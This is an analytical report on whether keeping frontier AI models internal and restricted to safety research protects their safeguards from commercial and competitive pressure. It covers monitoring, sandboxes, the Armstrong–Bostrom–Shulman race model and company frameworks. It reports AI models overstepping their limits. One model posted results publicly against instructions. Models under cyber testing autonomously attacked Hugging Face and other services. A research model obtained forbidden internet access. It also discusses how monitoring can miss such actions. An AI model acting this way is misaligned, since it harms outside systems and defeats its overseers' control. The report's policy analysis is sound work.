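# Does restricting an AI model to internal safety research protect its safeguards from pressure?

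## The proposal and the argument for it

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have usually trained a frontier model, tested it and then sold access to it. A model is a trained program like those behind Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT, and a frontier model is one at or near the limit of what such programs can do. During 2026 the leading companies held back some of their strongest models, and some of their staff now doubt that the next ones should be sold at all. A developer could instead let only its own staff use such a model, and only for safety research, which is work to make AI systems behave as intended or to detect and limit harm when they do not. The model would have no buyers, so nobody would have a commercial reason to weaken its safeguards.

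On 24 November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a story based on more than two dozen sources. It reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. Staff were debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models to the public and use them only inside the company that built them. Some questioned whether to train new models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), which summarized the Axios story, listed a middle option of narrower products with limited outside access and noted that neither company had announced a plan. Because the sources are anonymous, the story is evidence that the debate is happening, but not of how many people hold each position. Employees also told Mills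 they feared executives would choose profits over safety. An internal-only rule seems to address that fear in particular, since a model without customers brings in no revenue to protect.

Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had made the same case almost two years earlier, in January 2025. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* lists three dangers that exist even without a release. Outsiders can steal the model, employees can misuse it, and the model can pursue goals nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to machines outside the company's control.

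In one example from July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems, and OpenAI disclosed days later that its own models had carried it out (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). The model that led the attack was an internal one for "research-only" use, according to *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*.

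An unreleased model can still be dangerous, so the case for the restriction rests on a narrower claim, that it would free the people in charge of the model's safeguards from competitive pressure. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of harm from a model. For example, the system card (the technical document that accompanies a release) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 describes them as one underlying model, with extra safeguards in Fable 5, the version for general use, that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity (Anthropic, 2026). Inside a company, the usual safeguards are monitoring, isolation from networks, limits on who may log in, and tests that a model must pass before anyone uses it. Each of these takes time, costs money or is inconvenient, so someone will want less of it. Competitive pressure is the pressure to reduce safeguards because a rival may get ahead.

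### Who may use a model, and for what

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Access can be divided into five widening levels: the safety team, all the company's researchers, all its staff, outside partners the company selects, and the public. The first three are internal deployment. Release, meaning giving people outside the company access, begins with the first partner.

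Developers have recently stopped at several of these lines. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed a "Model 1" that the company did not expect to deploy widely even among its own staff, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). Nearly all staff can use other models. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses a METR chart that dates Anthropic's internal models by when most employees could use them. Between late February and late September 2026, those models scored on average about five points higher than the public ones on a capability index. Mowshowitz equates 1.5 points on that index with roughly a month of progress, which would put Anthropic's staff a little over three months ahead of its customers.

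Companies and newspapers tend to describe a model as unreleased even when partners have access to it, so those partners are easy to overlook. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld an earlier Mythos model from the public after it had exposed thousands of software vulnerabilities, but shared a version with certain companies so that they could strengthen their defences, according to Semafor's *Anthropic says Mythos model too powerful for release* (2026). Similarly, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that a small group of partners would get GPT-5.6 first, The Information reported.

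None of these circles limits what the people inside them do with a model. For example, Anthropic had no plans to release "Model 2", a stronger companion to Model 1, but used it "heavily" for coding, generating data and agentic work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In agentic work, a model carries out a task over many steps on its own. Some of this use may have served safety, but much of it was probably capability research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it faster or more cheaply.

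"Internal only" limits who may use a model, and "safety research only" limits what they may use it for. A company can adopt either rule without the other. It could keep a model inside the company and let every engineer write product code with it, or lend it to outside academics strictly for safety experiments. The debate that Mills reported concerns the first rule, and nothing in it would commit Anthropic or OpenAI to limiting what a model is used for. In this report, a "restricted model" is one under both rules. No leading developer is known to have one.

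The closest precedent for limiting what a model may be used for is a waiting period that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026. According to the wording quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. The rule allows every other use from the first day, including product work and sale. A restricted model, by contrast, could be used only for internal safety research, and the limit would not lapse after two weeks. Häggström thinks 14 days is hopelessly short, but the rule shows that a developer is willing to forbid some of its own research based on its aim, at least for a while.

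In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes that no model should help build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. Patel argues that a company that does not trust a model with the public should trust it even less with the next generation of AI, because monitors too weak to catch the model helping a user with a bioweapon will also fail to catch it planting flaws in its successor's training data. This is a serious objection to internal-only use such as Anthropic's use of Model 2. It is weaker against a restricted model, whose permitted work does not include building a successor, although the safety team would still depend on the same weak monitors.

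### The four premises

Laid out as an argument, the case that the restriction protects safeguards has four premises:

1. Pressure to cut a model's safeguards comes from selling it.
2. A model kept for safety research costs the rest of the company little.
3. The model's use stays within safety research.
4. The model stays inside the company.

The premise about selling has support from the CEO of a company that sells AI. In September, Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a race to the bottom, "spurred by commercial incentives", can make the risks of AI more acute. In November, he called such a race "very real" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), though he thinks competition over safety can counteract it. Commercial pressure may also have shortened the waiting period. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic adopted 14. A Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg,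 *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), attributed the gap to the need to balance safety against investors who want new models rolled out.

Selling a model would put pressure on its safeguards. Once a company has announced a launch date, every extra week of testing reduces revenue. A filter that blocks dangerous biology questions also blocks some legitimate ones, and the biologists who asked them may switch to a competitor with a looser filter. A model restricted to internal safety research has no launch date and no customers waiting for it. If its testing runs three weeks over, a research project starts three weeks late.

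Pressure could come from managers elsewhere in the company as well as from customers. If the restriction were very expensive, those managers would have their own reasons to push for cheaper safeguards or wider use. The best reason to think it would not be is that the model would have few users. Running a model takes computing power that developers also need for training, and the amount grows with use, so a few dozen researchers should need far less than millions of subscribers. The company also avoids the work of release, which according to Patel includes building filters and interfaces, arranging secure hosting with cloud partners, dealing with lawyers, and extra training for tasks such as slide design that matter only to customers. Unsold models are not unusual either. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it does not intend to release, and that Model 2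 was one of them. The company would also get some benefit in return for the expense, since safety work depends in large part on access to frontier technology, according to Sam Bowman's *The Checklist*, a 2024 essay on what Anthropic would have to do to succeed at safety.

A company gives up less by restricting a model that is only slightly better than its others. Mowshowitz estimates that Model 2 was only about a month ahead of Mythos 5 on the general index, so customers missed little. The gap was larger on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, where Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Reserving a model like that for the safety team would be a real sacrifice for every other research team, even leaving sales aside.

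The third premise, that use stays within safety research, faces the same difficulty. In its favour, the developer grants every account, knows each user by name and can log what they do. Stix and colleagues recommend written usage policies that set out who may use an internal system and under what conditions, with access tiered by need. A safety-only rule would be a strict version of such a policy. A small group of users also makes the model easy to pause. As METR points out, stopping internal use ends the risks that come from that use, although anyone who steals the stored model can still run it. A developer can halt work on a model before release, as OpenAI did when it paused portions of its work on one called Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Drift, the gradual widening of a model's use beyond its first stated purpose, would make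 pausing harder, because each new team that came to depend on the model would have something to lose from a pause.

Releasing a frontier model takes deliberate work, which helps keep a restricted model internal. Someone has to build the filters, sign the hosting contracts and decide to sell. As long as a company has promised customers nothing, it can leave this work undone without harming its reputation. But a decision not to release can be provisional. By June 2026, two months after judging a Mythos model too powerful for the public, Anthropic was releasing a general-use version of a newer one, with safeguards added for the purpose. If staff expect a restricted model to go on sale next year, they already have a launch to prepare for, and the pressure that the restriction was meant to prevent can begin well before the model has any customers.

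### What would count as protection

A developer might hope that the restriction removes all pressure on a model's safeguards, so that nobody in the company would gain by weakening them. This conclusion requires all four premises, and the premise about selling must mean that sales are the only source of pressure, not merely the largest. The conclusion would be false if even one team wanted the model's compute or one executive had a deadline to meet.

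A more modest aim is to reduce the pressure on the safeguards, compared with selling the same model. The restriction could achieve this even if the premises are only partly true. For example, a research deadline that managers can move by a month creates less pressure than a launch date that customers are expecting. Defending the restriction on these grounds would require evidence of how strong the internal pressures are, as well as evidence that the commercial ones are gone.

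The pressure might also come from a different source without weakening. Patel expects leading companies to release less as AI speeds up their research, because they stand to earn more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling today's models. Stix and colleagues anticipated this shift in April 2025, arguing that a company whose models automate its own research can pull further ahead of its rivals, and may cut back outside access to do so. Companies would then hurry because of their rivals' research rather than their rivals' products, and a ban on sales would not change that. The pressure would also affect different safeguards. Nobody would have a reason to loosen a filter meant for customers, but isolation, monitoring and tests before first use all slow down the researchers who work with the model every day.

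## Which safeguards an internal model has, and what they cost

A model that stays inside the company doesn't need filters against misuse by customers. It still needs safeguards against the three dangers METR identifies: theft, misuse by employees, and harmful actions by the model itself.

Monitoring probably costs more to run than the other safeguards against these. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity while it works, AI reviewers and investigating agents examine what the detectors flag, and people respond to the remaining alerts. A company can weaken such a system without switching it off, for instance by checking only some sessions or giving staff a day instead of half an hour to answer an alert.

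Isolation means running the model's code in a sandbox, a sealed virtual computer with no connection to the internet or the company's other networks. It uses little compute but is a daily nuisance. An experiment that needs web data has to wait until someone copies it in.

Access limits determine who may use the model and who may copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Logging records what staff asked for and what the model did. Storing logs is much cheaper than monitoring, but logs help only if someone analyses them. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends that, at a minimum, companies log all internal use of frontier models, analyse the logs and follow up on worrying patterns. Its author judged from public materials that companies did not monitor most internal use, even though they were using their models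 to write security-critical code.

A developer can also test a model before its own employees may use it. OpenAI now requires a "blocking" evaluation of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) before internal use of Astra and similar models, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). A blocking test delays researchers, who have to use an older model until the new one passes.

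### Helpful-only models

Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, such as those for help with a weapon. A helpful-only model is a version that lacks this training and tries to do whatever its user asks. Some research models lack it because they are unfinished. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training.

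Safety researchers often need a helpful-only model. To learn how much a model could help an attacker, they have to watch it try, because a refusal reveals little about what it could do for someone who got around the refusals, or who stole the weights and trained the refusals away. Researchers who build filters and monitors also need examples of bad behaviour to test them on. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the models in the Hugging Face attack ran with reduced safeguards for this kind of reason, "to allow for full testing of cyber risks".

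A rule that allows only safety research would therefore not eliminate models without refusals. It might even make their use more common, because a safety team would run a restricted model with its refusals off far more often than product engineers would. If so, the developer would have to rely more on other safeguards, especially isolation and monitoring. Some refusals are removed because the experiment would be worthless with them, so not every missing refusal is a safeguard lost to competitive pressure.

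### Lighter rules inside the company

Developers have generally set looser safeguard requirements for internal models than for released ones. Anthropic made this difference explicit in October 2024, according to the changelog in its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The change concerned the ASL-3 deployment standard, a set of protections that Anthropic now applies to models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. A model for general access still had to pass intensive red-teaming, in which testers try to break its protections. For internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted users, Anthropic would instead rely on access controls and monitoring.

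Trusting employees more than the public makes some sense. A company can't identify the people who attack its public product, but it knows who its employees are, and they have contracts and managers. Anthropic reasoned similarly in May 2025 when it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees would be capable of stealing a model, and that those few did not significantly affect the risk. But trust in employees only addresses misuse by employees, not the risk that a model takes harmful actions nobody asked for. That risk depends on which systems the model can reach and whether anyone is watching.

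Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and gave this danger more attention in the July version. It plans an "eyes on everything" state for when AI could automate AI research, in which it logs all critical development work and uses AI systems to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Its recommendations to the industry for that stage include accounting for internal tools with fewer restrictions than products.

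OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 required safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk before the company could deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field. Only a model that reached the next level, "Critical", also needed such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI planned to deploy it.

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, asked developers what they required before a model went into broad use inside the company. Three companies gave different answers in July. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment, but it logged all internal use and kept the logs for at least 30 days. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI said it had formal requirements, less strict than those for release, and reported many safeguards, including live monitoring. OpenAI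 cited its framework's rule on Critical models and added that it had no such models.

A later round that year from the Future of Life Institute also covered Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two companies said they gave staff access to helpful-only models only if they applied with a legitimate research need, and only for a limited time. One company claimed to put the same effort into managing risk for internal and external deployments. Outside evaluators had finished their safety tests before broad internal use at one company. At another they had finished only part of their testing by then, and at a third they finished afterwards.

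These are companies' own answers on a multiple-choice form, and a tick next to "live monitoring" doesn't show how much traffic a monitor covers or how quickly anyone responds. Two episodes at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 are more informative because the company had to explain what its safeguards had missed.

### The long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that can work on a problem by itself for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff monitored access to it, and they saw behaviour that the company's existing tests had not captured. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it posted its results on a public website despite instructions to share them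 only on the company's internal chat.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions. It also replaced checks on single actions with a monitor that reviews the whole session, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something no one would have approved. When engineers replayed a small set of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and, over the next several weeks, to 20 July, observed no serious circumvention.

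The case gives some support to the idea behind a restricted model. The model had few users and no customers waiting for it, so OpenAI could withdraw it, repair it and restore access. The replay is weaker evidence that the repair worked, because it covered few sessions and could not reproduce them exactly.

It also shows that safeguards can come under pressure even without customers. The first version of the new safeguards was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has kept tuning it to cause fewer unnecessary interruptions, which the company says has not weakened it. A researcher whose overnight run was stopped by a false alarm has much the same complaint as a biologist whose harmless question was blocked by a filter, but has more power to do something about it. When the monitor paused a session, the user reviewed the alert and could let the model continue after judging the alert false, so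 the decision rested with the person who most wanted the work to continue.

### The Hugging Face incident

The day OpenAI published this account, its investigators connected the intrusion at Hugging Face to OpenAI's models, which had been taking cybersecurity tests. The models also broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), four other services that the company did not name. In an update on the incident, OpenAI (2026) described the unreleased model involved as a research prototype that it had never intended to release. OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted that model.

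OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had not extended the safeguards of its released models to all internal tests. Some ran without the instructions, review systems and classifiers that restrain a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked surrounding systems in the same kind of test and found that the ChatGPT setup could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold.

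The tests also ran without monitoring, although OpenAI had been monitoring many of its large training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had already improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. One internal team had noticed some of the forbidden activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp its significance, and the tests resumed.

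Among models whose safeguards are publicly known, this prototype comes closest to one restricted to internal safety research. It had no customers and no launch date. Most definitions of safety research would include the tests it was taking at the time of the incident, which OpenAI runs partly to decide which safeguards its models need. OpenAI had no commercial motive to cut the prototype's safeguards, yet they were weaker than those on the products it was selling.

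It is harder to say whether competitive pressure contributed to the gaps in safeguards. Some were necessary for the test, since a model that refuses to attack anything cannot show how well it attacks. But the lack of monitoring was not, because a test can be monitored without changing the result. OpenAI says it concentrated its monitoring on other kinds of work that it had considered riskier. Its account does not settle whether that was an honest misjudgement or the result of a shortage of compute and engineers.

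### The August pause and its price

Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. This paused some projects, and OpenAI reviewed each one to decide whether it could safely resume. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

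OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs and tests continued. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

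Monitoring became compulsory for all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, it covered all tool use. The most serious alerts now go to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the work, so the user no longer makes that decision alone.

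According to OpenAI, this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers (inference is running a model, as opposed to updating its weights in training). A team that spent a fixed compute budget entirely on inference would have to give up about a sixth of that work if all of it were monitored. The 20% figure is an average, and it varies a good deal between kinds of work. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI will not bill customers for the extra compute. The company therefore has to absorb the cost itself.

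The 20% is less of a concern for a restricted model, because that cost rises and falls with use and the model would have few users. Other costs don't shrink in the same way. Whether ten people use the model or a thousand, engineers have to build secure sandboxes and separate the networks, and someone has to be available to answer alerts at night. With so few users, each experiment would carry a large share of these fixed costs, which might well draw the attention of a manager looking for savings.

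OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the secured environments first, while a significant number of other Astra projects stayed paused. If OpenAI had had a restricted model, the safety team would presumably have been among the first to resume work. This shows that a company under strain can put safety research ahead of work that makes its models more capable, at least for some weeks and just after a public embarrassment.

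The stricter rules stayed in force after August. OpenAI again paused the training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after its monitors, which were running this time, detected a research model with internet access it should not have had, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed with internet access barred, and that outside reviewers had found gaps in the internal monitoring that OpenAI says it has since closed.

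By November, OpenAI had organised its safeguards into three stages: research, use by employees, and release. A model has to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Before employees may use a model outside the research environment, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors can detect unsafe actions. The release stage adds more tests, some by outside parties, and a review of the alerts from internal use. A model restricted to internal safety research would never reach the release stage, so outside parties might never test it unless its developer specially arranged for them to.

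OpenAI left gaps in its internal safeguards, then used compute and accepted weeks of delay to close them, which counts against the view that competition always weakens safeguards. However, the two-week pause in August applied to models that OpenAI meant to deploy, and a company has a commercial reason to make sure that a model it plans to sell does not attack other companies. The prospect of sales can therefore give a company a reason to fund safeguards, even though it can also put them under pressure. The monitoring that OpenAI built for its own use of Astra later served as the pattern for monitoring the released version. A developer would have to fund safeguards for a restricted model without the incentive of future sales.

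OpenAI also slowed down without assurance that its rivals would. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. According to Constantin, Anthropic saw no need to slow down. In February it had withdrawn its earlier promise to pause, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

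## Competition between companies when nothing is sold

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause because it feared that if it paused, less careful developers would set the pace. That fear doesn't depend on having customers, so laboratories that sold nothing could share it, as long as each cared about what the others might build. If companies would race even with nothing to sell, then selling a model is not the only source of pressure on its safeguards.

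### How an unsold model helps a company race

Suppose a company trains a strong model and uses it only internally. Its researchers use the model to write code, run experiments and produce training data, so they get more done. They finish the next model sooner, and that model helps them finish its successor sooner still. A rival with weaker tools falls further behind with each new model.

Stix and colleagues call this a "winner takes all" dynamic. They describe AI researchers as the scarcest and most valuable labour in an AI company, which makes their work especially tempting to automate. They also think it likely that companies will use a growing number of their most advanced systems only internally, possibly for as long as those systems are in use.

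OpenAI's Astra gave the company an advantage of this kind before it went on sale in September 2026. Two days after the launch, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote that Astra had probably been "our biggest competitive advantage" while it wasn't generally available. He added that productivity had jumped so much that some plans moved forward by six months (quoted in *Living One Model Ahead*, Liberty, 2026). Sottiaux had a new product to promote, so he may have overstated the effect. But even someone in charge of a product valued the model most for what it did before customers had it.

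More careful evidence comes from a small METR team that reviewed Anthropic's internal data on its models, compute and staffing over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic's models now get better at clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as they used to (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. These figures are rough. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. It is also unclear whether messier work has sped up as much.

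Some of that help probably came from models that nobody outside Anthropic could buy. The company finished three unreleased models between July and October, according to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese news report on METR's findings. The newest, Model 4, scored 178.6 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 174.5 for Opus 5.5, a public model. At Mowshowitz's rate of 1.5 points a month, that gap was nearly three months. It may have narrowed when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. But the index could understate how useful an internal model is for research. Mowshowitz suspects it did for Model 2, because Anthropic may not have bothered to train that model in many general skills.

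A three-month gap between Anthropic's internal and public models means that a company can withhold its best model from sale and keep benefiting from it. The gap does not establish a three-month lead over OpenAI, which also has unreleased models. Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly when it announced that it had no plan to release Model 2.

Anthropic also treats information about its research as valuable to rivals. It redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...".

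### A race model without customers

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed this kind of competition mathematically in *Racing to the precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain ability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is its ability minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster, which would leave every team with nothing.

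In a race between two companies, one has an ability of 1.0 and the other 0.8. Each knows the other's ability and thinks losing to the other would be as bad as a disaster. The weaker company therefore loses nothing by cutting its safety to 0, which gives it a speed of 0.8. The stronger company can match that speed with a safety level of 0.2, but if it took any more precautions, its rival would overtake it. In the model, a tie counts as a win for the stronger company, because it could always go very slightly faster. The stronger company therefore wins with a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster.

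The outcome is better if losing is less bad. Suppose a company still gets half the prize's value when its rival wins safely. The leader can now choose a safety level of 0.4, for a speed of 0.6. The weaker company could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, but would then have slightly less than a 20% chance of the full prize. Letting the leader win gives it a 40% chance of half the prize, which is worth at least as much, so it has no reason to cut further.

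In general, the leader's safety level is the gap in ability divided by the share of the prize that the loser forfeits, up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.2, this gives:

| Share of the prize lost if the rival wins safely | Leader's safety | Rival's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 20% | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0% |

The calculation doesn't depend on what the prize is, whether profit or the power to decide how the world uses superintelligence. Two companies that stopped selling their models but still wanted that power would stay in the top row of the table. Ending sales makes the race safer only if it makes losing less bad for the companies. It might do so to some extent, for instance because staff would have less to fear from a rival's success if their wealth no longer depended on market share.

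The model leaves a lot out. It has a single winner and a single choice of safety level, and precautions only slow a team down and make its AI safer. In practice, weak safeguards can slow a company too, as OpenAI found when it had to halt work after the Hugging Face incident. The result also depends on the gap in ability. If the two abilities were 10 and 8, the leader could take every precaution and still win easily. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that adding teams or increasing hostility between them can raise the danger. More surprisingly, the danger can also rise when teams know more about each other's abilities, because they then take greater risks.

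OpenAI's history supports the idea that companies can race without customers. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recalls that around 2017 the organisation sought much more compute than it had planned to use. Its researchers believed this was the only way to be at the frontier and influence the effects of very capable AI. OpenAI was then a nonprofit with no commercial products. Pachocki's strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly today is also non-commercial. He argues that defenders will need them against dangerous AI built or used by others. Pachocki may understate the commercial motives because OpenAI now has products to sell, but the motives he gives would still apply if sales were banned.

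### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The founders announced that its first and only product would be a safe superintelligence, and that their business model would insulate safety, security and progress from short-term commercial pressures. In the same announcement, they planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, so the company aimed for speed from the beginning even though it had nothing to sell.

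The company also faced pressure from investors and rivals. By spring 2025 it had raised about $3 billion at a reported valuation of $32 billion, and investors at that price expect an eventual return. That summer, Gross left for Meta, which had reportedly tried to buy the whole company. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever saw advantages in staying out of market competition until the work was ready. But he also saw value in letting the world experience powerful AI along the way, and left open the possibility of releasing something earlier.

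At that point the company still had no product and had published no safety framework. Senior people from Safe Superintelligence were later among roughly 1,337 employees of AI companies who publicly asked the US government to help them pace AI progress, according to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes the newsletter Import AI. Their support suggests that working without customers has not convinced them that a company can set its own pace, though they may have been worried mainly about other companies' models.

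Safe Superintelligence is an example only of a company that sells nothing. It does capability research, so its models are not restricted to safety research, and outsiders know too little about its safeguards to compare them with those of companies that have customers.

### Whether a restricted model enters the race

A model used only for safety research wouldn't write the training code or choose the training data for its successor, so in the terms of the race model, it would add nothing to the company's ability. Switching off its monitoring might let a safety experiment finish sooner, but it wouldn't speed up the next frontier model. This is a good reason to expect less competitive pressure on a restricted model's safeguards than on those of a model like Model 2. The reason depends entirely on the rule about what staff use the model for, not on the rule against outside access.

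Rivalry could still affect the model indirectly, because companies may need the results of safety research before they can go ahead with other work. OpenAI, for instance, requires tests of alignment and monitoring before employees may use its strongest models. Pachocki expects AI progress "to increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". If the safety team is using a restricted model to develop monitoring tools, a week lost to a slow sandbox could delay the next frontier model by a week. The managers waiting for that model would have a competitive reason to want a faster sandbox, even if everyone obeyed the safety-only rule.

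How much this matters depends on the project. Managers in other departments might rush a team that has to approve next month's training run, but they are unlikely to rush one that is spending several years studying how models form goals. A company that needs a safety team's results also has a reason to give the team enough staff and compute, so the pressure could come with some benefit.

Competitive pressure would threaten the restriction itself more than the monitors and sandboxes. If only the safety team can use the best model, everyone else has to work with a weaker one. This slows the company down, so in the race model the restriction counts as trading speed for safety. Executives who feared losing could leave the other safeguards alone and give the capability researchers access to the best model.

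A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how quickly a company could lose its lead by not using AI. Suppose it is three months ahead of its rival, and both are working at the pace they would manage without AI. If the rival then uses AI to double its pace and the leader doesn't, the lead disappears in three months. If AI raises the rival's pace by only 40%, the lead lasts seven and a half months. The doubling and the 40% increase are METR's figures for Anthropic, applied to a rival here only as an illustration. A real company would also lose less than this by restricting one model, because its other teams could keep using the rest of its models.

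How much a company gives up by restricting a model therefore depends on how much better that model is. Model 2 was only a modest improvement on Mythos 5 overall, but Mowshowitz considered the earlier jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview equal to several ordinary releases. A company that reserved a model like that for its safety team, while its rivals used theirs for everything, would give up a great deal. But safety researchers would especially want to study such a model before anyone else relied on it.

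### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both account for competition in their safety frameworks. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*, OpenAI said in its April 2025 revision that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm what the rival had done, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

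The clause about rivals covers the safeguards required in a whole field of capability, such as cybersecurity, and makes no exception for internal models. In practice it would mostly affect released models, because the 2025 framework required safeguards during development only at the Critical level. OpenAI was still applying the framework in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, but the clause may have been changed or removed since the 2025 version.

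Such a clause is based on the idea that a company should count only the danger it adds. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines this idea. A company can compare its new model with a competitor's, with its own previous model, or with the state of the world at some earlier date. These comparisons can be useful because catastrophes are rare and their absolute probability is hard to estimate.

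But competitors' behavior is a poor argument for weakening the safeguards on an internal model. If a rival already sells a model that will help anyone make a weapon, a second company's filter prevents less harm than it used to. The rival's carelessness does not, however, make the second company's own networks safer, and a model that breaks out of them or sabotages research inside them is a new danger in any case. The argument that rivals have already done the damage therefore mostly fails for a restricted model, which leaves the company with the argument that it needs to go faster.

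Anthropic's policy is more open about that argument. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". One reason it gives is that a responsible developer that fell behind would lose its ability to do safety research, though it adds that this situation has not yet arisen. If a comparison with other developers' risks plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must both explicitly approve the risk report.

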